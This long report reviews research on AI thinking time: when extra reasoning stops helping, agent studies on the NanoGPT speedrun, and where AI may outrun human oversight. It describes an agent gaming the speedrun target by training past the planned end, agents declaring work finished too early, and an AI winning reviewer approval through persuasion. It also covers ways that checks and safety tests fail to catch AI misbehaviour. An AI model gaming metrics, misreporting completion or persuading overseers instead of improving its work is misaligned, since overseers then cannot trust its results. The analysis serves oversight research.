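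Caldarella and colleagues looked for answers that a model reached and then abandoned, without lengthening its reasoning. They cut off a finished chain of thought after each step and made the model answer from the reasoning up to that point. Qwen3 scored 55.8% on the science questions in GPQA with its full reasoning, but would have scored 77.9% if it had always stopped at its first right answer.

That gap is an upper limit on what a model could gain by stopping at a better time, because identifying the first right answer requires the answer key, and some early right answers are lucky guesses. On a question with four options, a model that guessed at random at four points would be right at least once 68% of the time. Luck probably doesn't explain everything, since the researchers found more harmful overthinking on questions without answer options, where a lucky guess is less likely.

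### Training models to stop

Training has made some models better at matching the length of their reasoning to the difficulty of the question, but there is much less evidence that training stops them from abandoning right answers.

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on simple and difficult questions and found none that thought for the right length on both. By October 2026, *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) had reported a model, trained to set its own reasoning length, that wrote least on easy questions and most on hard ones. But longer reasoning doesn't always help on hard questions. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length mattered mainly on questions a model could solve some of the time. On questions it almost never solved, accuracy stayed low at any length.

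Caldarella and colleagues measured the harm more directly by counting how often models found the right answer to a question with images and then lost it. A simple rule that stopped the model once its answer had stayed the same for two steps cut the length of the reasoning by 70%. But the share of questions with lost right answers rose from 10.1% to 14.1%, perhaps because stopping early prevented some models from returning to the right answer. A model trained to decide when to reason lost right answers on 8.6% of questions, compared with 11.1% for a model trained to think more, with nearly the same accuracy and less than half the length. The two models differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that learning when to reason reduced the harm.

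Some training methods may also make long reasoning less risky. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that DeepSeek R1's longest answers to mathematics problems tended to be wrong, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking got 84.4% of the longest tenth of its answers right, a few points below its best. The extra text in Qwen's long answers was mostly harmless checking and rephrasing.

No published study seems to have repeated Gema and colleagues' experiments on the leading models of late 2026. The nearest results are encouraging but less direct. *Proof of Time* (2026) tests judgements of scientific ideas, and all 11 models improved when the limit on an agent's messages rose from 15 to 50. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 16.7% to 41.2%, while three other models dipped by one or two points at the largest limit. GPT-6 Astra showed no serious decline at high effort on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier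 reasoning. Neither test includes distractions designed to draw a model away from an easy answer, the kind of problem on which the Claude models of 2025 did worst.

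## Whether a plateau belongs to the problem or to the model

Extra thinking stops helping when no better answer exists or when the model can't find one that does. In Hex, the strongest programs split their games evenly with a perfect player, which is the best result the game allows. GPT-4o's results on the hardest round-trip puzzles stayed flat even though shorter routes existed, because the model almost never found them.

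A plateau may occur because the model can't solve harder tasks or find harder ideas, however much thinking time it is practical to give it. In that case, a better model should get past the plateau with the same information, tools and checks. If the limit is in the problem, no solver can get past it. For example, even a perfect forecaster would be limited by missing evidence.

### The apple-picking model

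Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improving an algorithm to picking apples. A robot picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches, while a slower person can reach the whole tree. If λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, then

share of apples left = λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on the human and the AI agent, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples per unit of spending. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only the human can pick.

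Suppose the agent can find 60% of the possible improvements (λ = 0.6) and works ten times as fast per dollar as the human (rates of 10 and 1). A human working alone finds 63% of the improvements with one unit of spending. The table shows the share found under three ways of spending the money.

| Total spending | Agent only | Human only | Agent up to 0.26, then human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 38% | 10% | 38% |
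| 0.26 | 56% | 23% | 56% |
| 0.92 | 60% | 60% | 77% |
| 2.00 | 60% | 86% | 92% |

By the time spending reaches 0.26, the agent has found nearly everything it can. Of all the improvements, 44.4% remain, and the human could find any of them, but only 4.4% are within the agent's reach. The agent searches ten times as fast but has a tenth as many improvements left to find, so the next dollar buys the same progress from either. After that, the human is the better buy. The switching point is generally ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H)] / r_A. Once spending passes about 0.92, a firm that never switches does worse than one that used only humans.

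A second run of the agent adds less value than the first. Raising the agent's budget from 0.26 to 0.52 adds about 4 points to its total, while the same increase adds about 18 to the human's.

The model also explains how an agent can break a record without being able to replace the people who set the previous one. If humans have already found half the improvements at every height, 30% of the original total is still within the agent's reach. The first agent therefore makes rapid progress, but a second copy of it finds almost nothing left.

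Several of the model's assumptions are too simple. It assumes a sharp line between low and high apples, but if difficulty increases gradually, the agent's curve will keep rising slowly. It also assumes that humans have unlimited reach, although AI disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture after mathematicians had failed to for decades. Finally, it assumes that one improvement never leads to others, but Cunningham and Shetty note that in practice a human discovery can create new work for agents.

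In a short draft, *Expenditure on Agents* (2026), Cunningham argues that agents currently either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all, with few tasks in between. If so, spending on agents is a poor guide to their value, because it can stay small even when their work is very valuable. Suppose 1% more spending on agents raises the value of their work by only 0.2%. A firm that maximises value minus cost will then spend just 20 cents for each dollar of value, because each further dollar would add less than a dollar of value.

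### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight powerful GPUs. The record fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 90 seconds in March 2026. METR (2026) counts four recent records credited to AI agents and notes that developers of much larger models have adopted ideas from the contest.

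In July 2026, METR used the speedrun to compare spending on agents with spending on people. It measured the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and humans would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than humans on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. Those records took about 140 hours and improved the time by 9.8% in total, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also used a language model to estimate the work behind every record, then scaled up those estimates to match the interviews. It settled on 16 hours per 1%, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

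METR then ran six models, each starting from record 78, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could run experiments in parallel on 32 GPUs for up to five days and spend up to $10,000, including GPU costs. The harness encouraged agents to continue, since they often declare a job finished too early.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a final improvement of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced an improvement of about 4%.

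The better agents (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8) kept gaining roughly the same amount from each doubling of spending, into the thousands of dollars. But METR assumes that humans gain another 1% from every further $2,500, so they eventually overtake any agent that gains a constant amount per doubling. An expenditure horizon therefore marks where an agent becomes a worse buy than a human, which can happen well before the agent reaches a plateau.

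### How far to trust the horizons

Noise made the agents look better than they were. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that keeps its best result will sometimes keep a lucky one. When METR reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times, all the gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared.

Some of the remaining gains were of little use. One of Opus 4.8's changes kept training past the planned end until the model reached the target, and the contest's maintainer would have rejected it as brittle. The maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, but described the agents' work as mostly "fiddling with knobs". The maintainer's favourite change was GPT-5.5's overhaul of how the program loads its data, which the agent found by studying how long each step took.

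The estimate of human costs matters even more. If a 1% improvement costs humans $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400, but that is more than METR spent, so the figure depends on extending the agent's curve beyond the end of the run. The true human cost could well be higher than METR's estimate of $2,500. That estimate leaves out the roughly 500 hours of background thinking and discussion that one contributor reported over a year, or 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records.

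The harness also wasted money. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because the agents had so many GPUs constantly available. METR expects a better harness to reach the same improvements more cheaply but not to find much larger ones, though it didn't test a more economical version at the same scale.

Contamination is a problem whenever agents work on a public contest. In earlier runs from a 2024 record, Opus 4.7 openly applied improvements it remembered from later records. METR left those runs out of its main results, and none of the models could name improvements made after record 78. Starting from record 78 may also have put the agents at a disadvantage, because it already included some AI-written improvements and so may have left fewer that were easy for AI to find.

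### Results with later models

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, tested 18 models in 153 runs on another version of the contest. Agents could change only how the contest's model learns, and they were scored on the number of training steps instead of the time. They had no internet access and started from a method that needed 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600 steps.

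The next table shows how much of the gap between 3,290 and 2,600 steps each model's best run closed in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model | After one day | By the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

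By the ninth day, Fable 5 had doubled the progress it made on the first day, which is far from a plateau. However, Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs and continued only the most promising one, which favours the models in this table. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, or 8% of the gap.

These results don't give an expenditure horizon, because Prime Intellect didn't estimate what the same progress would cost in human labour. The starting point was also much easier to improve than the one in METR's study, where contributors had already made 78 rounds of improvements. Opus 4.8 cut the number of steps by 8% here, whereas it cut the time by 1.5% in METR's study.

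Almost all the models found similar ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. The better ones ran their experiments more carefully. They repeated borderline tests, retried ideas that had failed under an earlier version, and removed changes that had stopped helping. Some of the difference in how far the models got therefore came from telling small improvements from noise, rather than from having ideas that other models missed. In a few trials on models such as Fable 5, raising the reasoning setting from "high" to "max" often made little difference.

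A model's stopping point also depends on its resources. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), agents using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 ran about 10,000 experiments over two weeks, and both beat the human record at the time, 2,990 steps. In the August runs, GPT-5.5 got no lower than 3,234 steps in about a day. Its May result may be partly due to other people's submissions, which the agents in Prime Intellect's previous experiments had relied on heavily.

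### What AI costs compared with people

METR's time horizons are further evidence that agents plateau before people do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) examines a METR chart of how time horizons grow as the spending limit per task rises. Every agent's curve eventually flattens, while the human line keeps rising in proportion to cost.

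Ord marks the start of each plateau at the point where a 10% increase in cost makes the time horizon only 1% longer. For each hour of equivalent human work, Grok 4's cost rose from $0.40 at its most efficient to $13 at the start of its plateau. OpenAI's o3 rose from $40 to $350, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. Ord concluded that the cost of the best performance was rising faster than the length of the tasks, so the longest tasks a model could do might be too expensive to be practical.

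Ord warned that the OpenAI figures might be several times too high, because METR had estimated them from the prices of an older model. The straight human line also doesn't show that a person stuck on one hard problem will keep making progress. METR measures tasks by how long people take, and people are paid by the hour, so an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task by definition. METR's interviews about NanoGPT are better evidence on that question, although they cover only one contest.

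In METR's data on individual runs, however, when leading models succeed at tasks near their time horizons, they cost about 3% as much as human labour. This ratio has not risen from one leading model to the next. AI bills have grown mainly because the models complete longer tasks, which would also cost more with human labour.

These two calculations measure different things. Ord divides the spending limit needed to reach a time horizon by the length of that horizon. The limit has to be high enough to allow rare successes on much longer tasks, because those successes raise the estimated horizon. For GPT-5, reaching a horizon of one to two hours takes a limit of over $10 per task, but its successful runs on tasks of that length had a median cost of $1.29, which is closer to what a customer pays for a typical success.

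The 3% figure excludes failed runs, and models may succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for them. If half of all runs fail and each failure costs as much as a success, the cost per success doubles to 6% of the cost of human labour. AI would still be far cheaper than people at these tasks.

But each model can complete the tasks within its reach at low cost and still gain almost nothing from a larger budget on the rest. Cunningham describes this pattern, which is compatible with both calculations. Ord's curves are better evidence of where returns flatten, while whether AI work is affordable is better judged from the ratio.

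### Exchanging training for thinking time

A developer can improve results by training a larger model or by giving a smaller one more time to think. Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much thinking to match the larger model. Villalobos and Atkinson had earlier estimated a factor between 10 and 100.

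An example in the same analysis suggests a smaller factor. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond's science questions, the best models in one training range needed about 111,000 tokens, while those with a tenth of the training needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. Jones found a similar rate in Hex, where ten times the training replaced about 15 times the search. Ruiloba Portilla compared different models, so some of the difference on GPQA may come from better training methods rather than more computation.

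The amount of thinking needed to make up for less training grows quickly. At 25 times the thinking for each tenfold cut in training, a model with a thousandth of the training would need almost 16,000 times as many tokens. An answer that takes the larger model 100,000 tokens would take the smaller one about 1.6 billion.

The smaller model will often plateau long before that. In the apple-picking model, thinking longer leaves λ unchanged, while more training can raise it. More thinking and more training can replace each other only on tasks that both the smaller and larger models can do.

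Ruiloba Portilla also compared two models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model was trained with about nine times as much computation and scored higher on every test. On a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each extra token. On a customer-service test, the smaller model gained more per token, perhaps because the test was easy enough for it. Each comparison used only three reasoning settings, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the results suggest that on harder tasks, extra thinking is a poor substitute for training.

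### What happens when a better model arrives

If a newer model levels off at a higher score with the same information and setup, the old plateau belonged to the older model. Ruiloba Portilla made this comparison with models grouped by half-year of release. Later groups scored higher at the same token budget, but every group's curve still flattened. AISI found that newer models also tend to gain more from very large budgets. So the plateaus in these tests were mostly due to the models' limited ability rather than the problems themselves.

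The NanoGPT results, which cover a shorter period, support the same conclusion. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* reported that leading models struggled to reproduce known improvements even with detailed hints, but a year later agents were finding new improvements themselves.

A plateau that persists across successive models is harder to interpret, because the models may share a gap in their training data, a harness that loses their notes or a grader that can't recognise a better answer. Changing these one at a time while keeping the model fixed can rule out some explanations. Showing that no solver could do better requires separate evidence, such as a perfect player in Hex or a mathematical proof of the best possible result.

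Even a long record of human effort is not enough to show that a plateau belongs to the problem. From January 2025 until the NanoGPT record reached 67.56 seconds in 2026, all but three improvements cut the time by less than 5%. The next record cut it by 41%, to 39.9 seconds. In October, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) described a method that cut it by another 83%, to 6.7 seconds.

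Brunborg used the computer's mostly idle CPUs to build a table of which tokens tend to follow each short sequence in the training text. The language model takes the most likely next tokens as extra input and learns how much weight to give them, so it doesn't have to memorise rare phrases. At METR's rate, an 83% cut would equal about 178 successive 1% improvements, or $440,000 of human labour.

METR's agents started at 85.56 seconds and cut about one second. When their progress became very slow, a 92% reduction was still possible in the contest. However, AI may have helped with some of the later records, and METR's version of the task may not have allowed such a table.

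## Where AI is likely to outrun human oversight first

Oversight is people's ability to judge an AI's work and to correct or stop it. People can still oversee an AI that is far better than they are at a task. For example, no person can match a chess engine, but anyone who knows the rules can tell which side won.

### Three ways to fall behind

People fall behind AI in production when they can't do the work themselves, in comprehension when they can't follow how the AI did it, and in judgement when they can't tell whether the result is good. They can fall behind in one of these without falling behind in the others.

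| Work | Could people produce it? | Can they follow it? | Can they judge the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture | They hadn't in 80 years | Yes | Yes |
| A chess engine's moves | No | Often not | Yes, by who wins |
| A computer-checked proof with millions of lines | Not by hand in any reasonable time | Not in full | Yes, if they understand the statement |
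| A ten-year strategy for a bakery | Yes | Yes | Not for years, if ever |

The bakery's owners could have written the strategy themselves and can follow every sentence, but they still can't tell whether it is good. Oversight is weakest where people can neither judge a result nor follow the work behind it. Judgement matters most, because someone who recognises a bad result can reject it. Following the work is sometimes enough, since a reader who follows every step of a proof knows that the conclusion is right.

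### An argument from cheap checks

The evidence on thinking time suggests an argument about where AI will get far ahead first:

1. AI gets furthest ahead of people where extra thinking time keeps improving its results.
2. Extra thinking time helps most where checking an answer is cheap and reliable.
3. A check that helps an AI find good answers also helps people judge them.

If all three premises hold, AI should first pull far ahead of people in work whose results they can check even if they can't follow the reasoning. People would then fall behind in producing and understanding the work before they lost the ability to judge it, which would give them some time to adapt.

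AI can also get ahead of people in ways that don't depend on thinking time. It out-persuaded elite debaters mainly by delivering more information faster. But AI can only get ahead on tasks where it is possible to do better than people already do. More thinking won't help it beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses, because the adult can always force a draw.

Where there is room for improvement, extra thinking time can increase an AI's lead over humans twice, first by improving its results and then by letting developers train new models on them. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, describes how AlphaGo Zero did this in Go. A search improved on the moves the network suggested, the developers trained the network to predict the improved moves, and the better network then guided the next search. Within 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that had beaten the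 champion Lee Sedol. Its performance levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games against itself. Ord had not seen a laboratory succeed with this method on language models, and thought it might work in mathematics and coding but not elsewhere. In that case, AI would become superhuman in several areas but not all.

The idea that extra thinking helps more when answers are easy to check has wide support. Ord expects it to help most on objectively verifiable tasks, and also on tasks that require methodical reasoning or take people a long time. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, is sceptical of superintelligence but agrees that AI is much better at verifiable tasks than at others. There are exceptions in both directions. Anyone can confirm a record elliptic curve with a routine calculation, but new records are still rare. Chess engines gained a great deal from search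 even though they could only estimate the value of an unfinished game.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a check helps people as much as it helps the AI. This is true only if people can run the check themselves, it measures what they care about, and they get the result before any harm occurs.

A check also becomes less informative to an overseer when the AI has already used it to choose what to submit. If an AI submits only programs that pass a test suite, an overseer who runs the same suite learns nothing. Suppose one in 10,000 of the programs the AI writes is correct, and the suite passes every correct program and one in 1,000 incorrect ones. A submitted program then has a 9% chance of being correct. If it also passes a second suite of the same quality, which the AI has never seen and whose errors are unrelated to the first suite's, that chance rises to 99%.

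### What a formal proof settles

Computer-checked proofs fit the argument best. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math published a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and reversed, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups.

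The original proof covers about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Remmert and Waldecker use its history in *Big mathematics* to study the roles of trust and consensus in mathematics. Filling one important gap took more than 20 years and two volumes totalling 1,220 pages, according to a Chinese news report, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026). Long before AI wrote any proofs, then, mathematicians were relying on work that hardly anyone could follow in full.

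*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom's account of the work, describes how Axiom staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. The work exposed errors in the published proof. Most were minor, such as typographical errors and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. In the most substantial, the formal proof takes a different route to a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, verified every logical step.

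That settles whether the conclusion follows, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A two-line version in Lean says that no natural numbers satisfy it when n is at least 3. This version looks right but can't be proved, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement.

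The classification is much harder to read. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. At a minute per line, a person could read these in about 93 hours, while all 43.1 million lines would take about 360 working years. The formal check therefore makes the reading manageable, but someone still has to do it. In November, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

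The author considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right, because a wrong definition could easily make the theorem false, and a false theorem has no proof. But a proof catches some errors better than others. If a faulty definition left a real simple group off the list, the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would be false and couldn't be proved. If it added something that didn't belong, the claim would still be true, and Lean would still accept the proof.

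Sometimes the formal code proves a different result from the paper it accompanies. In OpenAI's October release, about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code had code that didn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a false proof through.

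A team led from Tsinghua University formalised four major theorems on the way to the classification. Han reports that the team's system stops and hands any doubtful material to a person.

Lean also can't be used to judge whether a theorem matters. It would accept a proof that some 40-digit number isn't prime as well as a proof of the classification. Mathematicians already knew that a great deal depends on the classification, but when a model produces hundreds of new results at once, someone has to decide which deserve attention. Narayanan sees effort in many fields moving from building to evaluation, which he argues is hard to automate.

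### Cyber attacks

An attacker usually knows right away whether an attack has worked, which helps explain why AI scores on hacking tests keep rising even at very large amounts of thinking time. But the victim may discover the break-in only after losing the data, so people can fail to prevent the harm even if they can easily judge whether an attack worked.

Defenders can use the check too, if they search their own systems first and repair what they find. However, they have to find every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one. If a system has 20 flaws and the defender has a 90% chance of finding each, independently, the chance of finding them all is only 12%. The defender's odds of staying safe may be better than that against an attacker with a similar model and budget, because models tend to fail on the same problems and the attacker will probably miss many of the same flaws. An attacker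 with a much larger budget may find more of the flaws the defender missed.

### AI research

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop about using AI to automate AI research. Participants expected human oversight to decline as AI did more of the work, because people could understand fewer of the results and would have less time to review them. For example, a researcher who spends 40 hours a week reviewing ten results would have four hours for each. If AI raised the number to 100, the researcher would have 24 minutes for each.

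Engineering tasks are easier to check than scientific judgments. Engineers write code, fix bugs and make programs faster, and can usually see whether they have succeeded. Scientists choose hypotheses, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. AI could speed up the engineering long before anyone can tell whether it makes good scientific choices.

This problem remains even with a precise metric. In the NanoGPT contest, METR could measure small reductions in training time, but the maintainer would have rejected some of the agents' improvements as brittle. Narayanan expects AI that improves itself to make large gains in speed and efficiency, which can be verified, but not necessarily in creativity, which nobody knows how to test well. Narayanan's team is trying to measure research judgement by giving agents problems that researchers have already solved but not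 yet published. The researchers then judge the agents' work. They are unusually good judges, but each has had to spend months on the problem first, so a company could not check thousands of daily decisions this way.

Developers already rely on other models for much of this judging. Toner and colleagues describe language models filtering training data and grading solutions at massive scale. If the grading models miss the same errors as the model they grade, people may see steady progress on every measure and not notice those errors.

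Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, propose building AI that is good at doing research with people, from the first idea to the experiments, instead of AI that improves itself alone. They argue that this is safer and easier to achieve. Their proposal would preserve people's understanding of the research but may be hard to sustain if people become the slowest part of the process. The workshop participants expected competition to push companies to automate as fast as they could.

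Of the cases considered here, AI research seems to be where people are most likely to lose the ability to judge the work early. AI makes fast progress on the parts that are easy to check, but there are only weak checks on the choices that determine the direction of the research.

### Strategy and alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Some of this work is easy to check, such as whether a monitoring program catches a known kind of misbehaviour. But if an AI proposes a way to keep a more capable successor honest, people can test the method only on existing models, so the most important evidence arrives after they have decided whether to rely on it.

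More thinking time can make such work more convincing without making it much better. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 proposals, and reviewers' scores correlate with quality as weakly as the learned scores did in professional writing. The top-scoring proposal will look outstanding, but its quality will typically be only about half a standard deviation above average.

Developers can estimate how much to trust reviewers by planting known flaws in some proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch. This can overestimate the reviewers' ability, because planted flaws may be easier to spot than the ones an AI makes by itself.

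### When the overseer is the audience

When oversight of an AI depends on a person's judgement, the AI can win approval through persuasion without improving its work. The effect on ratings doesn't have to be large to matter. Suppose reviewers rate plans at 40 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and approve any plan they rate above 50. They will approve about a quarter of the plans. If persuasive writing raises every rating by ten points, they will approve half.

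The large persuasion experiments involved members of the public and political questions, so they don't show how easily an AI could sway a trained reviewer. But they suggest that limiting how much an AI writes to a reviewer could reduce its influence, because AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when its responses had to match theirs in length and speed. An organisation could also have one person question the AI and another decide.

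### The case that AI won't get far ahead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the three researchers who measured how often faulty programs pass their tests, think people will keep up in several of these areas. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that chess is a misleading example because it rewards fast calculation, which people are bad at, while most real tasks don't.

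In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially teams with simple automated tools. They think that much of the remaining error can't be eliminated and that people are already close to the limit. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. In the persuasion experiments they discuss, participants had little or nothing to lose by being persuaded. Some only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others gave up a £20 bonus to charity.

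So far, the forecasting results fit this prediction, since the best AI systems are about level with the best people. But the results would look the same if AI were still improving and had only just caught up, so results from the next year or two will be stronger evidence. AI has also beaten elite debaters at changing political opinions, but that doesn't show whether it can make people act against their own interests.

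*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, treats both predictions as false or soon to be false. Scott Alexander is less certain, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* he puts the chance that forecasting can still improve at about 70%. One argument against further improvement is a study in which the prediction markets of 2010 beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for films. Alexander points out that these percentages measure root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error), not the share of correct predictions.

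The difference matters because small changes on that scale can be useful. A forecaster who always says 50% has a root mean squared error of 0.5. A well-calibrated forecaster who is 62% confident in their pick for every match has an error of 0.485, which is 3% lower.

AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that Alexander extends the trend in AI forecasting too confidently, but also that he gives the "normal technology" view too much credit if forecasting error proves irreducible.

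A ceiling on accuracy would only partly protect oversight. An AI that forecasts no better than the best people could still make a million forecasts overnight, far more than people could review. The prediction about self-interest also offers little protection, because an overseer who approves a harmful plan usually believes that approving it is right.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if people had to review every AI decision, they would end up approving decisions without properly checking them, or their companies would lose out to less careful rivals. They instead recommend audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs, reversible actions and access limited to what each system needs. These measures would limit the damage from an agent that tries to delete a database, but would do much less about bad advice that people choose to follow.

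Their later work puts more weight on these outside limits. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that many limits on AI's power are external, and should be, so that an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. In July 2026, Narayanan said that a surprising number of tasks are like predicting the weather a year ahead, which chaos makes impossible for any intelligence. Narayanan also said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI improving itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call for a broad set of defences in which alignment is one part and society's resilience is central.

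Narayanan describes the future as a race between people who use AI and AI acting alone. People can win only where they add something to what the AI does alone. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay acknowledges that in chess, a person working with an engine can hardly do better than defer to it. If that becomes true of reviewing AI research, a person may still sign off on every result without providing any oversight.

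### Safety tests with small budgets

A safety test can miss a dangerous ability if the tester gives the model less thinking time than a later user will. For example, no model completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network using fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 20 million would have recorded only failures.

The number of attempts also matters. If a model succeeds at an attack once in 1,000 independent attempts, a tester who runs it ten times will almost certainly see no success, while an attacker who runs it 1,000 times will probably get one and will recognise it. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below one in 1,000, the tester would need about 3,000 failures in a row. At $10 per run, that would cost $30,000 for a single task.

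Testers with a small budget can learn more by recording partial progress, since a model that completes 25 of 32 steps is more worrying than one that completes two. They could also give models hints, as in the olympiad experiments. If a model fails alone but succeeds after reading a short sketch of the right approach, a longer search might find that approach without help.

Ord recommends that regulators test what models can do with large thinking budgets instead of relying only on training computation. The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law uses a threshold of 10²⁶. According to Ord, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might match one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times as much thinking. This would work only on tasks within the smaller model's reach, and Ord notes that current methods often plateau. Ord therefore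 doesn't suggest abandoning the thresholds. One option is to add a lower threshold for models trained to use a lot of thinking time. The EU law's code of practice already requires developers to account for thinking time.

### Who can afford large budgets

When performance depends on thinking time, people who pay more get better AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord recalled Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a person on the street drink the same Coke. Ord thinks this kind of equality is over for AI, and cites an OpenAI subscription that costs ten times as much as the ordinary one. Customers can also concentrate their spending on the problems that matter most. For example, they might use 1,000 times as much thinking on one hard question as on an easy one.

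High running costs would slow the spread of new abilities. If a model needs 100 times as much computation per task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Ord suggests that the first AI systems to match people at a job may cost more than the people do, which would give policymakers and safety researchers time to study them before they transform the economy. Stealing a model would also become less profitable, because the thief would still have to pay to run it. But high running costs offer little protection against someone who needs only a few excellent answers, for example about biological weapons.

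Outsiders may not see the most capable systems. If developers use large thinking budgets to train the next model, as with AlphaGo Zero, they could make great progress before releasing anything. Ord argues that governments should require companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near future.

A check that usually takes little computing power can take a lot when the work is large enough. Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the author's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled. Anthropic wanted the check to succeed, but an outside reviewer can't count on such help from a company that would prefer not to have its claims examined.
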